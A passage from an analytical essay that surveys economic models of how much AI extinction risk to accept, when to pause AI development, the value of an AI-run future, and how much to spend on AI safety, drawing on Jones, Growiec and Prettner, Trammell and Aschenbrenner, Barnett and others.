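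Tom Houlden's online post *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), named after Jones's paper, adds both options. Houlden first lets consumption grow at 2 percent a year whenever the AI is off, and spreads the extinction risk over the years it runs. Running the AI then adds only the difference between the two growth rates, and extinction destroys a richer future. In one case close to log utility, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, AI growth of 10 percent and a hazard of 1 percent, running the AI is not worthwhile at any discount rate below 7 percent. The case for the 4 percent gamble in Jones's first model therefore depends on AI being the only source of growth.

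Houlden then lets the planner pause before switching on an AI that brings 30 percent growth and a hazard of 1 percent a year. Safety work during the pause lowers the hazard by 10 or 20 percent a year. At the 10 percent rate, a five-year pause reduces it to about 0.6 percent and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. In his original results, pausing was worthwhile only if safety improved fairly quickly and either utility was mildly curved or the discount rate was low. At higher risk aversion, it was best not to pause.

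That last result was partly due to a programming error. In August 2025, Houlden added a note that his code had settled on local optima, meaning choices better than their near neighbours but not the best available. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where he had reported none. The change makes sense, because a more risk-averse planner gains less from extra consumption and so should be in less of a hurry. With γ at 2, a discount rate of 5 percent and a hazard that falls by 10 percent a year, the best pause is about two and a half years, but it raises expected welfare by less than a tenth of one percent.

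### A planner who tolerates almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026, first circulated in 2025), Growiec and Prettner use similar mathematics but reach much more cautious conclusions. They suppose that AI can do every economically valuable job better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. Growth then rises from 1.75 percent a year to perhaps 30 percent if the AI's goals match human welfare, and everyone dies at once if they don't. With a discount rate of 3 percent and their preferred risk aversion of 1.5, the highest tolerable extinction risk is 0.28 percent. With a risk aversion of 2, it falls to about 0.001 percent, or one in 87,000.

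One sentence in the paper gives the main result as 0.0028 percent, but the correct figure is 0.28 percent, as in the table and the later discussion. The table also repeats an entry, listing the tolerable risk for 5 percent growth, a 1 percent discount rate and a risk aversion of 1.5 as 0.17 percent when it should be about 0.11 percent.

Most of the gap with Jones comes from the value placed on a year of life. Jones adjusts his utility function so that a year of life is worth six years of today's consumption, whatever the risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a minimum consumption of 1, below which people die. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 on this scale. That is so far above the minimum that people already get nearly all the utility they could ever have, 99.5 percent of it at a risk aversion of 1.5. The next table gives the implied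 value of a year of life, and the tolerable risk if that value were 6 and everything else stayed the same.

| Risk aversion | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

At Jones's figure of $40,000 for a year's consumption, a year of life valued at 430 years of consumption is worth about $17 million, and one valued at 47,000 years of consumption is worth almost $1.9 billion. Nobody's behaviour suggests that they value a year of their own life at $1.9 billion. The very low tolerances for extinction risk therefore result from where the utility function starts, and the evidence for a risk aversion above 1 doesn't support them by itself.

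Growiec and Prettner also leave out any gain in longevity. If half a percentage point of their 3 percent discount rate reflected deaths that a successful AI would prevent, the tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 1.5 would rise from 0.28 percent to about 17 percent. They agree that lower mortality would favour accepting the risk, but they expect the danger from badly aligned AI to be far greater than the other extinction risks AI could remove.

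Their planner is less cautious about later dangers. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept AI that was certain to cause extinction, as long as it happened at least 196 years after the takeover. This nearly matches the 0.28 percent result, because at a 3 percent discount rate everything after 196 years carries about 0.28 percent of the total weight. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, the planner would accept certain extinction after about 63 years.

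### How curved is utility?

The answer depends heavily on the value of γ. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates from individual behaviour and read most of them as above 1. Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, instead uses evidence on how much more people pay for safety as they get richer. In a model like Jones's, the percentage rise in the value of a life for each 1 percent rise in consumption should equal γ + 1/v. Published estimates of that rise range from 0.5 to 1 percent, so with v at 6, γ is only about 0.3 to 0.8.

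With γ this low, utility has no upper limit, so in Jones's second model any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for unlimited consumption. In his first model, with γ at 0.5 and a 1 percent hazard, the planner would never switch the AI off, because each extra year would raise expected utility even as humanity's chance of surviving approached zero. Jones finds this kind of result unappealing and gives it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1.

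However, an unwelcome conclusion doesn't show whether utility flattens at 55 times the average American income, and neither do the estimates that Lashkari uses, which come from the range of incomes people have today. The evidence from individual behaviour has the same limit. It also concerns risks that people take with their own money, and Growiec and Prettner warn that such choices may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They add that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies with unusually little fear of risk may end up deciding for everyone.

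### When no gain buys any risk

If the objective is to minimize the probability of catastrophe, counting only the danger from AI, every cutoff in Jones's table becomes zero, because neither unlimited consumption nor a cure for cancer makes extinction less likely.

If AI only raises consumption, a planner with a sharply curved utility function chooses nearly the same policy as one who minimizes the probability of catastrophe. At a γ of 5, the planner in Jones's model accepts at most a 0.6 percent risk of extinction in exchange for 10 percent growth, because income above today's level adds little utility compared with staying alive. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff at the same γ rises to over 25 percent. For planners with γ at 2 or more, the disagreement between the two objectives therefore comes mostly from AI's medical benefits.

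Growth can still matter to someone who minimises the probability of catastrophe if it changes that probability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress across all sectors usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage of technology and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. They make an exception for cases where the acceleration directly adds to the danger, and developing an AI with a large transition risk may well be such a case.

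### Is a 10 percent chance of extinction like losing 10 percent of people?

Jones's planner considers a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person faces a 10 percent chance of dying either way. Jones notes in his conclusion that many people feel the two shouldn't count equally, and that this could justify lower cutoffs for acceptable extinction risk.

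A 10 percent chance of extinction is equivalent to losing a tenth of humanity for someone who takes the person-affecting view and counts only life-years. On the impersonal view, the equivalence holds in Jones's model because birth and death rates are fixed, so a population that loses a tenth of its people always stays a tenth smaller than it would have been. Real populations can recover. Suppose the gap closes by 3 percent a year and the planner discounts future welfare at 2 percent. The loss from a tenth of humanity dying is then 0.1/(0.02 + 0.03), or 2 years of the world's total welfare, while the expected loss from a 10 percent chance of extinction is 0.1/0.02, or 5 years. The extinction risk is two and a half times as bad, and the ratio grows as the discount rate falls.

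This affects the 29 percent cutoff, which comes from weighing deaths prevented against extinction risk. In Jones's model, a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts the additional people. If families instead had fewer children as lives lengthened, keeping the population the same size, total life-years would not rise, and the cutoff for a planner with an impersonal view would fall back to 4.9 percent. It would remain at 29 percent for a planner who counted only people alive today and discounted their welfare at 1 percent a year.

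Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for treating extinction differently from individual death. A family line can survive individual deaths by having more children, but no number of children protects against a disaster that kills everyone. They suggest that modellers can account for any extra weight society gives extinction by raising the discount rate. That doesn't work for a one-off risk at launch. In their results for a risk aversion of 1.5, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent leaves the tolerable risk almost unchanged, at 0.28 percent.

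A more direct method is to multiply the loss from extinction by a chosen weight. In Jones's case with γ at 2, 10 percent growth and a halved death rate, the cutoff falls from 29 to 17 percent if extinction counts as twice as bad as the loss of everyone's expected welfare, and to 4 percent if it counts as ten times as bad. As the weight increases without limit, the cutoff approaches zero, its value under the catastrophe-probability objective.

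## Does valuing the far future always favour delay?

People who value the far future often favour delay, because they count extinction as an enormous loss, while people who care mainly about those now alive often favour speed. But both preferences can reverse under different assumptions about population, background risk and the worth of a world run by AI.

### The standard case for delay

Advocates of a long pause often rely on a short calculation that doesn't discount the future. Suppose a superintelligent AI launched today has a 60 percent chance of going well, and fifty years of safety research would raise that to 75 percent. Suppose also that a good future lasts 100 million years and every other outcome is worth nothing. The pause uses up 50 of those years, or one part in two million. If a good future is worth 100, launching today has an expected value of 60, and pausing has an expected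 value of almost exactly 75.

The length of the future barely affects this result. If the future lasted only 10,000 years, the pause would lose half a percent of it and would still score 74.6. Background risk matters much more. At 0.1 percent a year, humanity has a 95 percent chance of surviving the pause, which lowers the pause's score to 71.3. At about 0.45 percent a year, the pause would have no advantage. A 20 percent chance that the pause never ended would also cancel its advantage, if a world without the AI is worth little compared with a good future.

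The calculation also gives a failed launch a value of zero. If AI systems instead took over and built a civilisation worth 70 percent as much as a good human future, then with background risk at 0.1 percent a year, pausing and launching today would be about equally good. These results all assume that fifty years of research would raise the chance of a successful launch by 15 percentage points.

### Lower discounting and longer lives

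In Jones's second model, a planner either launches an AI or never does. Jones tests longtermism in this model by lowering the annual discount rate on future welfare from 2 percent to 0.55 percent. The table gives the highest transition risk the planner would accept for an AI that immediately makes consumption unlimited.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Death rate unchanged, baseline | Death rate unchanged, less discounting | Death rate halved, baseline | Death rate halved, less discounting |
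|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 3.1% | 30.4% | 91.2% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 91.0% |

If the AI only makes people richer, lower discounting makes the planner more cautious, because ordinary growth would eventually bring most of the same gain in utility, while extinction would destroy the whole future. As discounting approaches zero, so does the highest extinction risk the planner would accept.

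If the AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting has the opposite effect. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a fall in the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent permanently raises annual population growth by half a percentage point. The planner adds up everyone's welfare, so this growth partly offsets the discounting. At the baseline, a successful launch slows the yearly decline in the weight given to the future from 2 to 1.5 percent. With less discounting, it slows the decline from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes the future count for eleven times as much as it would without the launch.

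With γ at 2 and utility at its maximum of 7, baseline welfare per person alive today is 7/0.015, or 467, after a successful launch and 325 without the AI. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/467, or 30 percent. With less discounting, welfare is 7/0.0005, or 14,000, after a successful launch and 1,234 without the AI, which raises the cutoff to 1 − 1,234/14,000, or 91 percent.

These results depend on many extra people. After a thousand years, an extra half a percentage point of annual growth makes the population almost 150 times as large as it would otherwise be. Jones argues that permanent growth isn't essential, giving an example where the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans permanently doubles the population, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve that.

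The example shows that the population doesn't have to keep growing, but it does have to become larger. If fewer births kept it on its previous path, the cutoff with less discounting would be 3.1 percent instead of 91 percent.

The reversal also depends on the planner having only one chance to launch. Suppose instead that the planner can wait, and that the risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year. With γ at 2 and the same benefits, including the halved death rate, the best time to launch at the baseline is after about 12.6 years, when the risk is 5.3 percent. With less discounting, it is after 14 years, when the risk is 4.6 percent. Lower discounting triples the risk this planner would accept in a now-or-never choice, but makes them wait slightly longer when they can. The enormous population gain is still available after a short delay, so the planner has little reason to accept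 a higher risk by launching immediately.

### Growing out of danger

A planner who wants only to minimise the total chance of extinction may still want technology to advance faster. Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the yearly danger depends only on how advanced technology is. If δ(A) is the yearly hazard at technology level A, and s(A) is the speed at which the world moves through that level, the cumulative hazard is

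X = ∫ δ(A) / s(A) dA,

and humanity's chance of surviving is exp(−X). Moving faster makes s(A) larger and X smaller. If a dangerous stage carries a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and lasts a century, the chance of catastrophe is 18 percent. If the world gets through it in fifty years, the chance is 9.5 percent.

Halting technological progress is the worst policy in this model, because any constant yearly hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions one would end in catastrophe. However, the speed of progress makes no difference if technology never becomes safe enough for the cumulative hazard, X, to be finite, because catastrophe is then certain at any speed.

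A long future therefore depends on the danger being temporary, and wealth is one reason to think it might be. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the idea from an earlier version of the paper, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. A larger economy may face a higher annual risk, but a sufficiently rich society would spend far more on safety, so reaching that point sooner could mean fewer years of risk. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, a term also used for pollution that increases as a country industrialises and later declines.

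In the version with policy, a planner gives up some consumption to reduce the hazard. Once it is worth spending anything on safety, the best policy satisfies

C^(1−γ) = β · δ · v,

where C is consumption, δ is the hazard, v is the value of civilisation's future and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to the planner's sacrifices. The left side is the utility gained by raising consumption by a small percentage, and the right side is the expected loss from the extra danger. If γ is above 1, the left side shrinks as people get richer while v levels off, so δ has to fall. It falls fast enough to give humanity some chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe forever. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard falls too slowly or settles at a positive level, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Spending must also be able to outpace the new dangers, so that a society which put all its additional wealth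 into safety would become safer.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation with γ at 1.5, today's hazard is about 0.1 percent a year and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from now on. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points. But because the hazard is still rising, the jump would also raise the chance of catastrophe during the next ten years from 1.1 to 1.3 percent. Someone who cared only about the next decade should therefore oppose the jump, while someone who cared only about humanity's permanent survival should welcome it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note in their slides that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

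### Does the growth argument apply to AI?

The argument works for a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, regardless of how fast technology advances. If technology advances slowly enough, humanity has some chance of surviving, but a large enough acceleration reduces that chance to zero. Speeding up AI without speeding up safety research is much closer to this counterexample than to the balanced case. If transition risk is 20 percent today and falls by 10 percent a year, launching now instead of in ten years adds 13 percentage points of risk, while the ten-year jump in the simulation removes only 0.7 points.

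Their result also weakens when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from living with it afterwards. If an experiment carries a 1 percent risk whenever anyone performs it, doing it sooner doesn't change the risk. If several experiments are more dangerous together than one after another, perhaps because nobody has time to learn from the early ones, faster progress raises the total risk. Good policy can reverse this when one safety measure covers many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Laboratory safety equipment doesn't qualify, because every laboratory needs its own.

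In a new version from December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer, so a planner doesn't have to choose between consumption and survival. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the new version, this rate can be finite if faster experimentation is more dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

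2PM goes further and concludes that a technological pause only increases exposure to danger. That doesn't follow for AI, because a temporary pause on one technology leaves the rest of the economy growing, and researchers can use the time to make the eventual launch safer. As Gan notes, slowing down adds months of danger from the AI systems already in use and doesn't by itself make stronger ones safer to build, so a slowdown is worthwhile only if safety researchers use the extra time well.

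The assumption of good policy is also hard to defend in a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has negative expected value. One commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of a 2019 draft of the growth paper, objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting failure of policy could overturn their result. They add that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since much of the benefit of growth in their model comes from strict regulation arriving sooner.

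### If the danger never ends

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who expect high risk for many centuries have less reason to reduce it now. If humanity will probably destroy itself later anyway, surviving this century is worth much less than the standard case for reducing risk assumes.

Suppose that each century carries the same risk r and that every century of civilisation has the same value v. The expected value of surviving this century is then

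v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

Removing all of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by r, so the gain is r × v/r = v, the value of one century of civilisation. This gain is the same whether the risk is 1 percent or 50 percent.

The value of reducing risk by one percentage point therefore depends on how much risk comes later. If the risk in every later century is 20 percent, the expected future is five centuries long, and a one-point reduction now is worth five years of civilisation. If the later risk is only 0.01 percent a century, the same reduction is worth 10,000 years. To get the enormous figures in *Astronomical Waste*, an analyst has to assume that the risk will fall sharply and stay low.

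Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for that belief, according to a *Summary* of his paper. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's 2020 model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology. If so, a richer society's willingness to consume less would not necessarily make it safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model survives this criticism because its hazard rises with technology, and the planner can reduce that hazard by banning dangerous uses or paying for protection. Their reply works for dangers that money or regulation can control, but leaves open whether superintelligent AI is one of them.

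A short expected future doesn't by itself justify an earlier launch, because it reduces the loss from delay along with the loss from a failed launch. The timing depends instead on the risk during the wait. Suppose the AI's 20 percent transition risk falls by 10 percent a year, and humanity faces a background risk of 20 percent a century until the launch. The best date is about 22 years away if a successful launch ends all danger, and almost the same if the danger continues afterwards but life is ten times better. Thorstad's argument has more force when an analyst weighs the far future against the interests of people alive today, since an expected future of five centuries no longer outweighs everything else.

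### Is a future run by AI a loss?

The standard case for delay treats an AI takeover that kills everyone like an asteroid strike that leaves the Earth lifeless. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, objects that the AI systems would presumably survive and might build their own civilisation and settle other stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", which would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died but would not destroy the long future that Bostrom wanted to protect.

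An expected-value model can represent this disagreement with one more parameter, w. This is the value of a future run by AI systems that have replaced humanity, divided by the value of a good human future. The standard case sets w to zero. The next table shows how the best launch date changes with w for an analyst who counts only the far future. The transition risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. The background risk, from disasters that leave no successors, is 0.1 percent a year.

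| Value of an AI-run future (w) | Best launch date | Transition risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 52 years | 0.09% |
| −1 | 36 years | 0.5% |
| 0 | 29 years | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 22 years | 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 7 years | 9.4% |
| 0.95 or a little more | Now | 20% |

If AI successors would be nearly as valuable as humans, an engineered pandemic that kills everyone is a far greater loss than an AI that kills everyone, because the pandemic leaves no successors. An analyst who gives the far future full weight should then want the AI launched soon, before some other disaster wipes out humanity and leaves nothing in its place. A planner who minimises the probability of human extinction would wait 29 years whatever the value of w, because human extinction counts as a catastrophe whether or not AI successors remain.

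Much of the dispute about w concerns consciousness. Bostrom warned of a technologically impressive world with nobody to enjoy it, "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks this worry depends on the mistaken assumption that living tissue has a special quality that sophisticated AI systems couldn't reproduce. But even conscious systems might spend their resources on things that humans would find worthless. In an online reply to Barnett's post, Charlie Guthmann suspects that an AI which wiped everyone out would turn resources into welfare less efficiently than he would want. Defenders of AI successors can answer that he is judging by human values, and that whether those should be the standard is what is in dispute.

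Nobody has good evidence about w, but uncertainty alone doesn't remove the longtermist case for caution. Someone who thinks an AI-run future is equally likely to be worthless or as good as a human one should use the average, 0.5, which shortens the wait from 29 years to 22. A small chance of a very large value has more effect. AI systems could far outnumber people, so an analyst might give them a 10 percent chance of producing ten times as much value as people would and a 90 percent chance of producing none. The average is then 1, and a takeover causes no expected loss in the long run. An analyst who accepts that figure is basing the whole answer on a guess about machine consciousness.

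### Futures worse than extinction

The negative rows in the table describe an AI-run future with more suffering than happiness. The wait is longer in these rows, but not in proportion to the suffering. If a takeover is ten times as bad as a good future is good, the wait grows by only 23 years, because by then safety work has cut the transition risk to less than a tenth of a percent.

Fear of vast suffering can favour a policy with a higher probability of catastrophe. Suppose one policy has a 10 percent chance of extinction and otherwise leads to a good future. Another has a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 1 percent chance of suffering ten times as bad as a good future is good, and otherwise also leads to a good future. If a good future scores 100 and extinction scores 0, the first policy has an expected value of 90 and the second 84. The first is therefore better in expectation, although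 its probability of catastrophe is 10 percent and the second's is 6 percent.

Guthmann points out that Bostrom's argument assumes a future full of life from Earth would be good on balance. If an analyst instead expects even a successful AI launch to produce more suffering than happiness, delay loses nothing and the best policy is never to launch. That analyst may still oppose AI, but can't do so by arguing that extinction would waste a wonderful future.

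### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett favours acceleration mainly because it would bring people alive today better medicine, higher incomes and a wider range of products sooner. He mostly leaves the far future out of the calculation because he thinks nobody can predict it. Even with plenty of data, housing experts disagree about what a policy will do over the next twenty or thirty years. Almost nobody would accept a devastating war because someone had calculated that its benefits over the next billion years would outweigh its harms.

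Guthmann replies that some distant effects are easier to predict than others. An observer five million years ago who learned that humans would evolve could not have predicted much of human history, but might have guessed that humans would dominate chimpanzees and that chimpanzee numbers would fall. Extinction also has a fairly clear main long-term effect, since an extinct species doesn't return. Barnett's stronger point is that a pause may only postpone a world run by AI. If so, an advocate who counts the benefits of a pause over millions of years has to show that it would permanently change what that world is like.

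He would accept a one-year delay to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to reduce it by one point. He says that nearly a billion people who might otherwise have been saved would die in those ten years. That number looks high, since Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 620 million over a decade, but a lower number would hardly change the argument.

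These two examples show only that Barnett values a year's delay at somewhere between a tenth of a percentage point of extinction risk and ten points. In the earlier model of life-years for people alive today, a year's delay is worth roughly two points. Someone who minimises total extinction risk, with a background risk of 0.1 percent a year, would value it at about a tenth of a point, the bottom of the range. Barnett's examples are therefore compatible with a considerable pause if safety research works well.

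His opposition to a pause depends more on his view of the facts. He thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. He says current models have become better at following users' wishes and safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is deceptive. If he is right that waiting wouldn't make AI safer, even a planner who wants only to minimise total extinction risk should oppose a pause.

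The historical comparison is limited because engineers can learn from a plane crash, but nobody would be left to learn from an AI that killed everyone. Experience with weaker systems could still help if its lessons carry over to stronger ones. Another commenter, titotal, agrees that people learn to manage a technology as it spreads, but points out that they adapt more easily when change is gradual. This supports continued use of AI but gives little reason to make it advance faster than it already does.

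One reader suggested speeding up specialised medical tools, such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, while slowing down general-purpose AI. Barnett doubts that this would deliver most of the benefits. Large medical advances also need factories, supply chains and ways of getting treatments to patients, and he expects general-purpose AI agents to contribute far more. He thinks the abilities that make these agents useful also make them dangerous, so slowing them down would sacrifice much of the gain.

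Elsewhere, Barnett says he gives substantial weight both to people alive today and to an impartial view of all sentient beings over the long term. He favours acceleration because he finds the case for it clear when considering people alive today, and the long-term case for delay weak and uncertain. But an uncertain benefit still counts in an expected-value calculation. It can be ignored only if delay is as likely to make the long-term future worse as better, by similar amounts, and Barnett's doubts about prediction don't establish that.

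Supporters of acceleration also accuse their critics of comparing the long-run benefits of delay with only the short-run benefits of speed. A fair comparison does need the long-run benefits and costs of both. A pause might give governments time to build better institutions, or it might lead to permanent surveillance. Acceleration might let a freer society shape the first powerful AI systems, or it might give control of them to whoever took the fewest precautions. Starting a very long future a year earlier adds almost nothing to its value, so a longtermist case for speed has to rest on effects like these or on the dangers of waiting.

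## How much safety spending does each objective justify?

Unlike a pause, safety spending need not delay any benefits from AI, but it uses money that people would otherwise have spent on something else. Maximizing expected value therefore requires weighing lower risk against lower consumption, which economists usually do by putting a monetary value on small risks of death.

### The price of a small risk

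The value of a statistical life measures how much people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Estimates come from surveys, purchases such as smoke alarms, and the extra wages that dangerous jobs offer. US government agencies use values of around $10 million when they evaluate safety rules.

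Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values reducing the risk of human extinction at $10 million a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, $100,000 is between 5 and 6 percent of GDP a year. Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

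These sums are the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk the money removes.

### Jones's spending rule

In Jones's model, a person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c = y − x. At the end of the period, AI causes extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to enjoy a future worth V, which the model discounts by a factor β. The person maximises

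u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · βV.

One more dollar of safety spending costs u′(c) in lost consumption and gains −δ′(x) · βV in expected future life. At the best level of spending the two are equal. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c · u′(c) gives

x/c = η × δ × v.

Here η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage fall in risk from a 1 percent rise in spending, and v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so v is about 180 for a life valued at $10 million.

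Jones gets a rough lower bound by choosing low values. If the risk is 1 percent, and 1 percent more spending cuts it by only 0.01 percent of its level, then spending should be 1.8 percent of consumption (0.01 × 1% × 180). In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8 percent by assuming that spending was ten times as effective and the risk one tenth as large.

For the full calculation, he assumes that the danger comes in ten years and that no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, cutting a 1 percent risk to 0.75 percent. He sets risk aversion at 2 and gives no weight to future generations. Optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, optimal spending is 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

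Jones also ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk from 0 to 2 percent and the other inputs over wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

Counting more people raises the figures. If Jones counts one future generation as large as the present one, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. An online post, *The non-EA argument for increasing funding for AI safety*, uses foreign aid budgets to estimate how much people care about strangers alive today, and finds that including this concern more than doubles the 1.8 percent bound.

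### An error in the units

The safety spending in Jones's baseline result costs more than it is worth. Giving up 15.8 percent of consumption for ten years costs each person about $88,000 and lowers their risk of dying by a third of a percentage point. At Jones's own value of $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000.

The cause is a mismatch of units. Each period in the model lasts ten years, so income is a decade's income, but the value of life is set at 180 times one year's consumption, which is only 18 times a decade's. The same correction reduces the 1.8 percent lower bound to 0.18 percent a year.

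The next table shows the effect on the full model. The rows for 5 and 10 percent risk aren't in the published paper but extend its calculation.

| Extinction risk without spending | Best yearly spending, Jones's units | Best yearly spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

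After the correction, each of Jones's results for people alive today holds at ten times the risk he stated. With his other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. By a rough calculation, no spending would be justified in more than four in five of his simulations.

His conclusion can still hold for people who think the risk is larger. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. At 5 percent, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3 percent of GDP a year, even with no weight on future generations. But the claim that a 1 percent risk is enough no longer follows from his baseline. That claim requires either some concern for future people or a belief that money reduces risk more effectively than he assumes.

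Growiec and Prettner find that even with a catastrophe risk of about 1 percent, their planner would pay at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid it. This figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, so it is little help in deciding how much to spend on research that might fail. It also depends on a utility function that can place an extremely high value on life.

### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

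In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley are more optimistic about what money can achieve. They expect a set of American programmes against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

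With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in the catastrophe. The programmes would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. Shulman and Thornley use a low value of $7 million a life, which puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Discounting that at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefit came at the end, reduces it to $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the programmes pass the test even if only those people are counted. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

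The comparison with Jones shows how much the justified amount of spending depends on its effectiveness. In his baseline, the first $400 billion of American spending would lower each person's risk of death by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction about 12 times as large. Neither figure comes from measured results. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and judge whether the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them.

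AI is also a small part of their budget. They allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. By their own figures, the AI share would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Their argument therefore strongly supports spending a few billion dollars on AI safety, but it doesn't show that hundreds of billions would be well spent.

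Cost-benefit analysis also rules out some measures. A programme that cost $1 trillion and reduced risk by 0.1 percentage points would fail the test for the United States alone, though it might be worthwhile for a group of countries sharing the cost. Refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save few of the people now alive. Very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and useful products. A planner with longtermist weighting might accept all of these measures.

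Such a planner might also find no natural limit to spending. In the corrected version of Jones's model with a 5 percent risk, the best spending rises from 8 percent of GDP to 33 percent if extinction counts as ten times as bad, and to 73 percent if it counts as a thousand times as bad. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject a government that imposed such burdens. They want longtermists to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics and to persuade citizens that things like refuges are worth paying for. The analysis would then count citizens' willingness to pay as a benefit, and governments would fund the refuges. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, that would justify up to $1.65 billion a year of government spending.

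They argue that applying the test would sacrifice little safety, because the most effective measures are cheap enough to pass it and later ones achieve less. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered disease escapes and a 10 percent chance that an escaped disease destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1 percent. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't prove that the best measures against AI risk are the cheap ones. If only a long pause would work, the two approaches would leave very different levels of risk.

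### What asteroid defence suggests

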